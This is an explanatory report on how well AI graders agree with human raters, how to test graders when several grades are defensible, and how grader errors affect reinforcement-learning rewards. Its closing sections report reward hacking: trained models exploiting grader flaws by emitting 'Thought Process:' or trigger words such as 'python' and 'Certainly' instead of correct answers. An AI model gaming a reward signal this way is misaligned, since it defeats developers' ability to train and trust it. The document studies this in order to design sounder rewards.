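Averaging leaves in place whatever the graders have in common. If their individual deviations are independent, the correlations in the table imply how well the average of a huge panel of similar AI graders would match the average of a huge panel of similar people:

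r(AI, person) / √(r(AI, AI) × r(person, person))

The same reasoning gives the figures for smaller panels:

| Correlation with the average of very many people | Task quality | Linguistic acceptability | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI grader | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Very many AI graders | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| One person | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Two people | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

By this estimate, a huge AI panel would do slightly better than two people on task quality. On the other rubrics, it would do about as well as one person but worse than two.

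The researchers are more pessimistic, concluding that no number of these AI graders would match even one person on the subjective rubrics. But they assume that each added grader helps about 0.6 times as much as the one before, and the benefit of averaging doesn't shrink that quickly. Even so, much of the gap remains with a larger panel, as it did after training. On a second set of health answers, fine-tuning three models on human labels made them use as wide a range of scores as people do, but it hardly changed the angle.

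### How far the comparison can be trusted

Only one of the rubrics was checkable, and AI graders might find it easier for reasons that have nothing to do with being checkable. But the pattern held separately for health, finance and everyday life.

Calling hallucinations subjective is also debatable. Whether an answer contains made-up content is mostly a measurement question, though a hard one without a reliable source to check. If so, AI graders in the study nearly match people on one measurement question but not on another, and the difference may depend on what a grader can check in practice.

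*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) is more favourable, concluding from earlier research that well-prompted AI graders agree with people in subjective domains at least as well as people agree with each other. Language may explain some of the conflict, because other studies found that AI graders do worse on material that isn't in English or depends on local culture. It can't explain the difference between the three rubrics, since they were applied to the same answers.

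### Objective, mixed and subjective tests

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six AI graders score a broader range of questions, with 25 items from each of six tests. The table shows the ICCs for scores given on a 0-to-5 scale and uses the researchers' labels for the tests. The last column is the average distance between the AI panel's mean score and the students' mean score.

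| Test | Label | ICC, people | ICC, AI graders | ICC, AI panel with people | Distance, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of two sentences | Objective-like | 0.978 | 0.969 | 0.905 | 10.2% |
| Toxicity | Objective-like | 0.953 | 0.963 | 0.862 | 13.0% |
| Moral choices | Mixed | 0.949 | 0.957 | 0.891 | 9.5% |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | Mixed | 0.881 | 0.820 | 0.565 | 15.7% |
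| Open-ended questions (MT-Bench) | Subjective | 0.899 | 0.632 | 0.517 | 8.5% |
| Summaries | Subjective | 0.930 | 0.573 | 0.582 | 10.0% |

Agreement between AI graders and people was high on the two objective-like tests and low on the two subjective ones, but the tests in between followed this pattern less clearly. AI graders matched people better on moral choices than on toxicity, and did badly on truthfulness, which is largely a matter of fact. Li and colleagues explain that the truthfulness items are hard to score without more context or a reference. Toxicity is also a strange example of an objective question, because Röttger and colleagues' annotators disagreed a lot about hateful posts until they had detailed guidelines.

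The AI graders also agreed with one another much less than people did on the subjective tests, unlike in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*. The number of scores averaged for each ICC, 12 for people and six for AI graders, doesn't explain the gap. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a single grader's reliability on the summaries would be about 0.53 for a person and 0.18 for an AI grader. A likelier reason is that this version of the ICC counts differences in strictness between graders as disagreement, while a correlation ignores them.

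On MT-Bench, the AI panel had its lowest ICC with people, yet the last column shows that its scores were closer to theirs than on any other test. This can happen when the answers are all of similar quality, because even small differences between graders are then large compared with the differences between answers, which lowers the ICC. A developer could use such a panel to get a rough average score, but shouldn't rely on it to pick the best answer.

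The scale affected agreement between the AI panel and people less than the choice of test did. Across all items, the ICC between them was 0.853 on the scale from 0 to 5, 0.840 from 0 to 100, and 0.805 from 0 to 10.

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) found a milder difference with ten newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3. The models rated sentences from 1 to 7 for sentiment and toxicity, using various prompts and scales. Their ratings were on average more than half a point from the human mean in 83% of the set-ups for toxicity, compared with 3% for sentiment. People also disagreed more about toxicity, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.68, compared with 0.86 for sentiment.

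The same models judged 600 answers to Humanity's Last Exam with the answer key and were right 96.5% of the time on average. But for 553 of these answers, the researchers took the graders' near-unanimous verdict as the truth, so a mistake that nearly all of them made would count as correct. People decided the correct verdicts for the other 47 answers, and on those, replacing one grading model with another changed the verdict 36.5% of the time.

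### Checkable questions can be hard

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested how well AI graders without an answer key could judge feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Fourteen models wrote feedback and then judged one another's. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models, and labelling five of those six sets took about 200 hours. Many different comments could help a student, but the experts classified each comment as simply valid or invalid. Invalid comments included wrong corrections and remarks about code that wasn't in the program.

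Most of the AI graders recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a grader with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would be right 90.7% of the time, while one that approved everything would be right 92.5% of the time. Accuracy alone is therefore almost useless here. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but recognised only 83.8% of the valid feedback.

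A majority vote among all 14 graders caught just 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting a comment whenever four graders objected raised this to 30.9%, and 95.5% of the valid feedback still passed. When nearly all graders lean towards approval, it is better to reject a comment after a few objections than to follow the majority.

Jain and colleagues also found a way to correct a model's overall score. If g is the share of its feedback that is valid, v⁺ is the share of valid feedback that the grader recognises, and v⁻ is the share of invalid feedback that it catches, the grader will approve this share:

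g × v⁺ + (1 − g)(1 − v⁻)

Suppose a grader approves 96% of valid feedback (v⁺ = 0.96) and rejects 25% of invalid feedback (v⁻ = 0.25). If it approves 95% of one model's feedback and 92% of another's, the true shares of valid feedback are about 95% and 81%, so a three-point gap in approval corresponds to a 14-point gap in quality. With human labels for five models, a regression based on the formula linking these rates estimated the share of valid feedback to within 1.2 percentage points. But the regression can't identify which comments are wrong, so a student would still receive them.

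Newer models did far better on a task with explicit criteria. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected 2,458 pairs for *RuVerBench*. Each pair matches a criterion with a long research report or a record of a programming session, produced by an AI agent (a model that carries out a task in many steps). They removed criteria that depended on personal preference or that nobody could verify from the available evidence, so nearly all the rest should be measurement questions.

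Two groups of people labelled every pair separately and agreed on 90.4% of them, with a kappa of 0.808. The researchers settled the disagreements by rechecking the evidence. They then scored people and models by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of met criteria and the share of unmet criteria that a grader identifies correctly. On research reports, people scored 94.5% and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 94.7%. On programming sessions, people scored 90.5% and the best model, GPT-5.4, scored 89.4%.

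A typical grader in the study by Jain and colleagues would have a balanced accuracy of only about 60%. The models in *RuVerBench* are newer, which probably explains part of the difference in accuracy. They were also given a criterion that specified what to look for, while a grader of programming feedback had to find the problems in the student's code without one.

Even with a clear criterion, a grader can check the wrong thing. In one example, which Peng and colleagues condensed from a real case, an assistant had hidden instructions not to reveal secret keys and not to mention this rule. When a user asked for a key, the assistant refused but quoted the rule. The criterion was whether the assistant had avoided quoting its instructions, but the AI grader passed the response because it didn't reveal the key.

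The amount of material also affects accuracy. The programming records averaged 49,400 tokens (units of text of roughly a word), about seven times as many as the reports, and nearly all the models did worse on the records. Every tested model's score fell, often by more than ten points, when it had to check four or five criteria at once in these records.

### Correct answers and preferred answers

Tests that use pairs of answers show that the same AI graders perform differently when the label is a fact than when it is a preference. In *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 21 AI graders chose the better answer in each pair. JudgeBench emphasises factual and logical correctness (*Diffusion Reward Models*, 2026). Arena-Human and PPE-Human record which answer people preferred.

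| Test | Average of 21 graders | Kimi K3 | Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 73.2% | 93.5% | 48.1% |
| RewardBench 2 | 84.6% | 94.4% | 48.3% |
| PPE-Human | 63.8% | 69.7% | 48.9% |
| Arena-Human | 60.4% | 64.0% | 47.2% |

Replacing the very small model with Kimi K3 adds about 45 points on JudgeBench but only 17 on Arena-Human. As in GDPval, people disagree about which work is better, so no grader could match every person's choice. The smaller gain therefore doesn't mean that Kimi K3 is bad at judging preferences.

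*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* leaves open whether AI graders miss qualities that people care about or detect them but give them less weight. Cao and colleagues tested this by having graders compare answers on separate qualities, such as clarity and detail. In a small study of 23 cases, the majority verdicts of the AI graders and of seven people matched on 54 of 55 such comparisons. But the two majorities chose the same overall winner in only 13 of the 22 cases where the people had a majority. This suggests that AI graders weigh the qualities differently from people, although the researchers had picked 21 of the cases because AI graders disagreed about them.

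Not all disagreement between AI graders is about weighting. When two graders chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the comparisons of separate qualities, but on only 64.2% of the comparisons of factual accuracy, where chance would produce about 50%. What looks like a difference in taste may therefore start with a factual mistake.

Cao and colleagues then calculated a new verdict from each grader's comparisons of 87 qualities, with weights fitted to each test's labels. Average agreement with people on MT-Bench rose from 62.1% to 78.5%, but Kimi K3's accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 93.5% to 80.5%. A weighted sum of qualities can apparently approximate people's preferences, but it is a poor substitute for working out which answer is correct.

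RewardBench 2 combines factuality, mathematics, instruction following, safety, focus and "ties". A ties item has several equally valid answers, and a grader should rank all of them, in any order, above the invalid ones (*FastGuide*, 2026). A single score can hide large differences between these categories. In *VERA* (2026), further training reduced a small grader's accuracy on safety from 81.4% to 50.4% but improved its results in every other category.

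Some of the labels are also questionable. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found a safety item in which the answer labeled best refuses, on copyright grounds, to write a *Game of Thrones* script. Another item required a choice between two reasonable recipes for Big Mac sauce. That is an interpretation question, but the key lists only one answer as correct.

### Cheap and expensive graders make the same mistakes

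Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared ordinary AI graders with two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted grade and write no text. The ordinary graders cost 16 to 357 times as much but were significantly more accurate in at most 6 of 27 comparisons with each decision model.

The two types of grader made many of the same errors. Rao and Callison-Burch took the 12 errors Jev made with the most confidence from each of seven sets of graded work, 84 in all. Three ordinary graders gave the same wrong grade in 96.0% of their verdicts on these items, compared with an expected 50.3% if their errors were independent. More expensive models from the same companies did so in 94.8%. The Decider did so in 86.5%, compared with an expected 47.9%.

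Some of these "errors" may be defensible. Of the 84 items, 72 had several human graders, who disagreed on 62 of them. The answer key was usually the average of their grades, rounded to the nearest grade. In one set of essays, nearly half of the averages fell exactly between two grades, so the rounding rule decided which grade counted as correct. On interpretation questions, an apparent shared error may therefore be a shared minority view. But the AI graders also made the same errors on some items where the human graders all agreed.

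Other studies also found that AI graders' errors are correlated. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the errors of ten AI graders had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent graders. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate models. In up to 28% of comparisons between two systems, one looked significantly better only because the analysis ignored shared errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine models from seven families did not perform meaningfully better than its best member.

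In *RuVerBench*, the errors of three leading graders overlapped by only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on programming sessions. These overlaps are low, but probably higher than independent errors would produce. Accurate graders make few errors, so if overlap means the errors both graders made as a share of all the errors either made, independence would produce only about 4% and 7%. Clear criteria may reduce shared errors, but they don't make the graders independent.

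### Comparing the results

Figures in the table below can be compared only within the same study and on the same measure. For instance, a correlation of 0.418 between two individuals doesn't necessarily show weaker agreement than an ICC of 0.582 between two panels' averages, because averaging raises agreement. The question-type labels follow this report's definitions, so some differ from the researchers' own.

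| Study | What graders judged | Kind of question | People with people | AI with people or the key | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* | Task quality | Measurement | 0.474 | 0.418 | Correlation of two graders |
| | Hallucinations | Mostly measurement, hard to check | 0.364 | 0.239 | Same |
| | Linguistic acceptability | Interpretation | 0.357 | 0.207 | Same |
| Li and colleagues | Truthfulness | Mostly measurement, no key | 0.881 | 0.565 | ICC: 12 people's average; AI average with people's average |
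| | Moral choices | Interpretation | 0.949 | 0.891 | Same |
| | Summaries | Mostly interpretation | 0.930 | 0.582 | Same |
| Vaugrante and Hagendorff | Exam answers, with a key | Measurement | – | 96.5% | Accuracy, partly against the graders' own consensus |
| Jain and colleagues | Feedback on programs | Mostly measurement, no key | – | Over 96% of valid and under 25% of invalid feedback | Share classified correctly |
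| Peng and colleagues | Criteria for research reports | Measurement | 94.5% | 94.7% (best model) | Balanced accuracy against settled labels |
| | Criteria for programming sessions | Measurement | 90.5% | 89.4% (best model) | Same |
| Cao and colleagues | Which answer is correct (JudgeBench) | Measurement | – | 73.2% | Average accuracy on pairs |
| | Which answer a person preferred (Arena-Human) | Interpretation | – | 60.4% | Same |

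## How can a grader be tested when more than one grade is defensible?

Developers usually test an AI grader on interpretation questions as if each had one right grade. They use the majority's grade as the answer key and count how often the AI grader matches it.

Suppose three of five lawyers call some advice proportionate. A test that accepts only the majority grade gives an AI grader no credit for agreeing with the other two, even though their grade is also defensible. The test also treats a three-to-two split like a unanimous verdict, so it can't show whether the grader recognises a close call.

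Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue that even the full split of grades, an obvious alternative to keeping only the majority's grade, can mislead because of how developers ask for the grades. Their paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, is the extended version of their *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*.

### One label or every reasonable label

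Most rating tasks use *forced choice*, where each rater must pick one label. Guerdan and colleagues propose asking each rater for a *response set* instead, meaning every label they consider reasonable.

Suppose people are judging whether an online comment is toxic. Sixty per cent accept only "not toxic". The other 40% find either label reasonable, and half of these pick "toxic" if they have to choose. Forced choice then records 20% for "toxic", although 40% consider that label reasonable. A platform that removes every comment for which at least 30% of people consider "toxic" a reasonable label would wrongly keep this one if it relied on forced choice.

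Collecting more forced-choice ratings wouldn't help, because very different opinions can produce the same 20%:

| Accept only "toxic" | Accept only "not toxic" | Accept either | Pick "toxic" under forced choice | Consider "toxic" reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| 0% | 60% | 40%, half of whom pick "toxic" | 20% | 40% |
| 0% | 0% | 100%, a fifth of whom pick "toxic" | 20% | 100% |

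Raters also make mistakes. Guerdan and colleagues combine both distortions in one equation:

O = F E θ*

Here θ* lists the share of raters who would accept each set of labels if they judged carefully. The matrix E describes how carelessness changes the sets they mark, F describes how they pick one label from a set, and O is the resulting split of labels when raters must pick only one. This model lets a rater accept several grades, whereas the earlier models gave each item or each rater one true grade.

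Suppose a tenth of the raters in the example who would accept either label overlook the toxic reading. The share who mark "toxic" as reasonable falls from 40% to 36%, and the share who pick it under forced choice falls from 20% to 18%. Forced choice therefore distorts the result far more than these mistakes do, though mistakes could distort it more if the raters were more careless.

The simplest solution is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both labels are reasonable. In the example, 60% would then choose "not toxic" and 40% "maybe", so no information would be lost. This is harder with longer scales, since a five-point scale has 31 possible response sets.

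### Combining the ratings

A developer still has to turn several people's ratings into something to compare with the AI grader. Guerdan and colleagues describe four ways, each with its own measures of agreement:

| Method | Result for the example comment | Suitable measures |
|---|---|---|
| Hard: keep the most common choice | "Not toxic" | Share of matches, Cohen's kappa, Krippendorff's alpha |
| Soft: keep the split under forced choice | 20% "toxic", 80% "not toxic" | Kullback–Leibler or Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measure how far apart two splits are |
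| Hard response set: keep every label that enough raters accept | Both labels, with a 30% threshold | Coverage: how often the grader's label is among those kept |
| Soft response set: keep the share who accept each label | 40% "toxic", 100% "not toxic" | Mean squared error between the two sets of shares |

The last method is a *multi-label* one, so its percentages needn't add up to 100.

The choice of method can change which AI grader looks best. Suppose a developer asks two graders about the comment many times, using both kinds of question:

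| | People | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick "toxic" under forced choice | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Mark "toxic" as reasonable | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Mark "not toxic" as reasonable | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Decision with a 30% threshold | Remove | Keep | Remove |

A test against the majority label can't distinguish the graders, because both usually choose "not toxic". Comparing forced-choice splits favours A, which matches people exactly. But B agrees with people on which labels are reasonable and differs only in how it chooses between them. When response sets are compared instead, the squared differences from people add up to 0.08 for A and zero for B, and only B leads to the right decision about the comment.

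Response sets don't determine how many people must find a label reasonable before the platform acts on it. Guerdan and colleagues treat that threshold as a policy decision. It is better to make the decision openly than to let it depend on how raters happen to break ties.

### How much worse is the usual test?

Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models as graders on 11 rating tasks. Graders chosen by the standard forced-choice comparison performed up to 31% worse than graders chosen by response sets. The figure in the early version of the study was 34%, but it came from only five models and one toxicity dataset.

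Guerdan and colleagues tested graders on tasks that included judging whether a text is toxic, whether one sentence follows from another, and whether a summary is fluent or factually consistent with its source. They asked each model for 10 ratings per item with each kind of question. They then measured how well the graders decided which outputs to remove and estimated how many outputs have a given property.

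The models resolved ties very differently. When they judged the fluency of summaries, the estimated chance that a model that chose "not fluent" under forced choice would also accept "fluent" ranged from 0.1 to 0.53. GPT-3.5 Turbo looked best on one forced-choice measure, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimated the share of fluent summaries most accurately. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo instead would have added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate.

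The usual test doesn't always fail. On one of the sentence tasks, choosing a grader by Cohen's kappa gave the same result as choosing by how well each grader estimated the share of items with each label. These models are old, but better models won't remove the problem, since much of it comes from how people's ratings are collected.

A more serious limitation is that nobody collected response sets from the human raters. The datasets contained only forced-choice ratings, so the researchers simulated the rest. If t is the share of raters who chose the label of interest, and s is the chance that a rater who chose the other label would have accepted it too, the share who consider the label reasonable is:

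t + s(1 − t)

For the example comment, t is 0.2. A quarter of the raters who chose "not toxic" would also accept "toxic", so s is 0.25 and the result is 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.4.

The researchers tried a range of values for s based on measurements of the models, so the 31% shows how badly the usual test could fail if people resolve ties in the ways simulated, not how badly it fails in practice. The comparison also favours response sets, because the researchers used the simulated response sets to define good performance.

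The same formula lets a developer reuse old forced-choice ratings. The developer can collect both kinds of rating on only about 100 items, estimate s from them, and apply it to all the forced-choice ratings. In the experiments, this worked almost as well as knowing s exactly. But the simulation used the same s for every item in a task, which is unlikely to hold for real ratings. With s = 0.25, even a comment that nobody called toxic would come out as 25% toxic, so a platform with a 20% threshold would have to remove harmless comments. A developer should therefore check whether s differs between clear and borderline items before relying on this method.

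### Testing agreement and disagreement separately

Another approach is to use the majority label where people mostly agree and to compare splits where they don't. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer, 2025) did this with 300 posts that TikTok had removed, from a dataset about the 2024 state election in Saxony. People answered five yes-or-no questions about each post.

Ruiz and colleagues divided the questions at a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.667, a conventional threshold for reliable labels. Agreement was above the threshold on whether a post was political (0.81) and whether it concerned Saxony's election or regional politics (0.74). It was below the threshold on whether the post was meant mainly to entertain (0.55), whether it was intolerant (0.48), and whether it encouraged reflection (0.38).

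For the two questions above the threshold, they used the F1 score to compare models' answers with the majority label. For the other three, they ran each model five times and compared its average answer with the average human answer. One measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the two, where lower is better. If three of five people call a post intolerant and a model does so in every run, the squared difference is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16.

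The 12-billion-parameter and 27-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 3 show why the separation is useful. Both had an F1 score of 0.95 on political content, so a developer who looked only at that question would have thought them equally good. But on intolerance, the smaller one had a Brier score of 0.17 and the larger one 0.31 (lower is better).

The larger version's score is worse than it may seem, because a model that answered 50% for every post would score no worse than 0.25 if the Brier score is the plain squared difference. Ruiz and colleagues suggest that training models to follow instructions makes them too confident, so they give nearly the same answer in every run even when people are divided.

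In Qwen 2.5 VL, the other model family tested, the largest model did best on the questions about entertainment and reflection, and a smaller one did best on intolerance. The results therefore don't show that medium-sized models are generally better on divisive questions.

The method also sorts whole questions, so if people split over whether a particular post is political, the test still uses the majority label. The Brier score compares forced-choice answers, so it can't distinguish a rater who sees only one reasonable answer from one who sees two.

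### Is the grader consistent with itself?

Comparing the split in an AI grader's answers with the split in people's answers can mislead, because the grader's answers can vary for no good reason. A grader that called every comment toxic in 40% of runs, at random, would perfectly match the human split on any comment that 40% of people called toxic. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found that AI graders' scores varied considerably between runs and were almost arbitrary in the worst cases.

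*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking a grader's consistency before comparing its grades with people's. It uses item response theory, which test designers use to separate a pupil's ability from the difficulty of the questions. The paper treats the quality of an answer as the pupil's ability and different wordings of the grader's instructions as the questions.

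The researchers used four versions of each set of instructions: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks, and one with a few synonyms. Under each version, the probability that an answer of quality θ gets a grade of at least k is:

P(Y ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − bₖ)))

The threshold bₖ is the quality at which the grader is equally likely to give a grade below k as a grade of k or higher. The number a measures how sharply the grade responds to quality. If a = 2 and the threshold for a 4 is 1, an answer of quality 1.5 has a 73% chance of getting at least a 4. If a typo in the instructions raises the threshold to 2, the same answer's chance falls to 27%.

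After fitting this model, Choi and colleagues calculate two measures:

- *Prompt consistency:* For each wording, they measure how much estimated quality varies among answers with the same grade. They then divide the standard deviation of these four figures by their average. The result should be below 0.10.
- *Marginal reliability:* This is the share of variance in the estimated qualities that reflects differences between answers rather than uncertainty in the estimates. It should be at least 0.7.

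Prompt consistency and marginal reliability are both necessary measures. A grader that gave random grades could be equally erratic under every wording of the prompt and so pass the consistency check, but its marginal reliability would be low.

None of the seven graders passed both checks on all 20 criteria. GPT-4o passed on six and Qwen3-30B on none. On the six criteria for judging images, all the graders had high marginal reliability, but small changes in wording affected their grades too much.

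Some failures came from the instructions or the scale. When GPT-4o judged how natural a chatbot's replies were, more detailed instructions and a request to reason step by step improved its prompt consistency score from 0.28 to 0.01 (lower is better). The same changes made Llama 4 Scout less consistent on coherence, where its score rose from 0.33 to 0.53. Replacing a three-point scale with a five-point one raised GPT-4o's marginal reliability on naturalness from 0.57 to 0.95. Choi and colleagues interpret low marginal reliability as a fundamental limitation of the model, but this result suggests that a coarse scale can also cause it.

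Since a consistent grader can still be wrong, the second stage of the test compares it with people. One of the two measures uses only the overall distribution of estimated qualities. If that distribution were symmetrical, a grader that ranked all the answers in reverse order could match people perfectly on this measure. The correlations for individual answers are more informative, and they were between 0.2 and 0.5 for text and close to zero for images.

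A consistency test also shouldn't require a grader to choose one label for each disputed item. A grader that marks both labels as reasonable in every run is consistent, and it may describe people's views better than one that always picks the majority's label.

### Doesn't this keep careless ratings too?

A majority vote discards many careless mistakes, along with the minority's opinions. If a developer keeps every rating instead, a rater who wasn't paying attention counts as much as one who found an unusual but defensible reading.

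Guerdan and colleagues reply that careless ratings do little harm when the aim is to choose between graders. Such ratings make every grader look worse, but they needn't change which one looks best. When errors were added to the human ratings in their simulations, the ranking of 50 artificial graders by response sets stayed much the same, while rankings based on matches with the majority label were less stable.

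This result is reassuring about random errors, but less so about errors in one direction. Suppose 40% of people would consider a comment toxic on careful reading, while grader X estimates 45% and grader Y 33%, so X is closer. If some people overlook the toxic reading and only 36% mark the comment toxic, Y looks closer. Over many items, such reversals cancel out only if people's mistakes are unrelated to the differences between the graders. They were unrelated in the simulation, but a real AI grader may overlook the same things people do, and would then score better on the test because it shares their mistakes.

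Rater errors matter more when a developer is estimating how many outputs are toxic than when they are choosing a grader. Suppose a tenth of raters choose at random among "toxic", "not toxic" and both. On a comment that 28% of careful raters consider toxic, about 32% of all raters would mark it as toxic, enough to cross a 30% threshold. Guerdan's guide to the study's software recommends checking raters' attention and modelling their errors. Having raters review their own labels, as in the work on sentence pairs described earlier, would also remove slips while keeping opinions they still hold on reflection.

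None of these checks can show whether a rater marked two labels in a response set because both are defensible or because the rater didn't know which was right. When raters judge whether a summary contradicts its source, the second explanation is often more likely.

### The cost in ratings

Measuring how raters split takes more ratings than finding the majority view. Guerdan and colleagues warn that one to three ratings per item are usually too few, whichever measure of agreement a developer uses. Their datasets had between 3 and 100 ratings per item for most tasks. If 40% of people consider a comment toxic, there is a 22% chance that none of three raters will mark it toxic. With ten raters, there is a 17% chance that fewer than three will, which would put the comment below a 30% threshold.

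Eight ratings on each of 200 items require 1,600 judgments, compared with 600 for three ratings each. Better response options can reduce the number of judgments needed. In the simulations, one rating per item on a task with an option for every response set was as useful for choosing a grader as three ratings per item on a task without those options.

Marking several labels may also change how long each rating takes. Guerdan and colleagues did not measure this, but they expect marking several labels to be easier than forced choice on yes-or-no questions, because raters don't have to struggle to break a tie, and slower when there are many options.

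Checking an AI grader's consistency takes only repeated runs and no human ratings, so it makes sense to do this first and collect several human ratings per item only for graders that pass.

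## How should the two kinds of question be rewarded in training?

When a developer tests an AI grader, the grades don't affect the answers, but in training they do. In *reinforcement learning*, a model writes answers, a grader scores them, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A grader that gives long answers higher scores would distort a test somewhat, but in training it would produce a model that writes long answers.

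*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that mistakes in applying a rubric only add noise to a test, but in training any consistent mistake becomes an incentive. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) relates the problem to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Many developers now use a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer gets an *advantage*:

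advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If four of eight answers earn a reward of 1 and the other four earn 0, their advantages are +1 and −1 respectively. If all eight earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

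Only differences within the group matter, so a model can improve its reward just by finding something the grader scores highly. Gupta and Joshi describe an AI grader that tended to approve any answer that opened like reasoning. After training on its scores, 94.26% of the model's outputs were just the words "Thought Process:".

### How developers already divide the work

Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes three kinds of reward. Rules check, for example, whether an answer follows a required format. Where a rule might reject a correct answer for its wording, an AI grader compares the answer with a reference answer. For requests without a reference answer, a reward model trained on human preferences scores the response. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a similar division, with rules for maths and code and a reward model for tasks such as creative writing.

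This is close to the two-track rule, but divides questions by whether a reference exists rather than by whether they have one right grade. One person's model answer can therefore still become the standard for a matter of judgment.

Reports from 2026 describe finer divisions. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) separates verifiable from non-verifiable tasks. On non-verifiable tasks, a reward model estimates how likely the response is to beat a fixed reference response, but a response with fabricated citations gets zero reward. Whether a citation is fabricated is a measurement question, although the rest of the task calls for judgment.

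*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report from Xiaomi, separates the two kinds of question item by item in its rubrics for office work. Code checks database values and file formats, and an AI grader judges more open-ended content. The developers also had the same model and different models judge items repeatedly. They used the agreement between these judgments to find ambiguous items rather than to set grades.

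Yu and colleagues at Huawei apply the same idea to questions about images. When they write the rubric, they label each criterion as verifiable or not. For a verifiable criterion, a language model extracts the relevant value from the answer and a program compares it with the answer key. For any other criterion, an AI grader gives no credit, half credit or full credit. In the bakery case, the model would extract "60 days" for the program to check, and the AI grader would judge the advice.

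### When a program or a key can check the answer

Suppose a checker passes a wrong answer with probability f and fails a right one with probability g. If r is the true reward, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is:

f + (1 − f − g) × r

A right answer earns 1 − g on average and a wrong one earns f. Gupta and Joshi cite error rates for two checkers on MATH-500, a set of maths problems:

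| Checker | f | g | Right answer earns | Wrong answer earns | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 0 | 0.104 | 0.896 | 0 | 0.896 |
| AI grader | 0.336 | 0.162 | 0.838 | 0.336 | 0.502 |

If the errors are random and f + g is below 1, right answers still earn more on average with either checker, so the model should learn the right thing, though more slowly with the AI grader. If f + g is exactly 1, the reward contains no information about correctness, and above 1, wrong answers earn more on average.

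Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested this by deliberately corrupting rewards. They trained Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs, with three tests for each problem. With accurate test results, its average score on other problems rose from 0.487 to 0.890. They then repeated the training with all the results reversed for a randomly chosen share of the groups. Reversing the results for up to 20% of the groups lowered the final score by less than one point out of 100. Reversing them for 30% lowered it by 2.0 points, although the formula implies that the difference in reward between right and wrong answers had shrunk by 60%. The loss at 20% is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

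How the errors were distributed also mattered. The best score with accurate results was 0.900. With 10% of results reversed, it was 0.891 when the errors affected whole groups, 0.864 when they affected individual answers, and 0.854 when they affected individual tests. Most of these settings had only two runs, but the difference has a plausible explanation. Suppose all eight answers to a hard problem are wrong. Reversing the whole group makes them all pass, so their rewards are still equal and the model learns nothing from them. If only one result is reversed, that wrong answer gets an advantage of about 2.6, and training strongly reinforces it. If each answer's result had a 10% chance of being reversed, at least one of the eight wrong answers would pass 57% of the time.

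Other results are less reassuring. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Llama 3.1 8B's training collapsed when 30% of questions had reversed rewards. In another, false passes did more harm than false fails when f + g was the same. With f + g at 0.7, the trained model scored 14.6 when most errors were false passes and 16.0 when most were false fails, compared with 20.8 without errors.

### Errors that a model can learn to cause

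The formula assumes that f is the same for every wrong answer. Suppose instead that a checker is perfect except that it passes any answer containing a certain phrase. The model is right half the time and uses the phrase in 1% of its answers. An audit would find a false-pass rate of only 1%. But an answer with the phrase always earns 1, while other answers earn 0.5 on average, so training will favour the phrase. Once every answer contains it, f is 100% and the reward no longer depends on being right.

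One of the studies that Gupta and Joshi review produced this effect with arithmetic problems. A model trained with an accurate checker got 85.6% right, but one trained with a checker that also passed any answer containing the word "python" got 0.6% right. When the checker rewarded answers that opened with "Certainly", the model stopped improving at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time did not cause this harm because it gave too little advantage. Whether a model exploits an error depends on how much reward the trigger adds and how often the model happens to produce it early in training.

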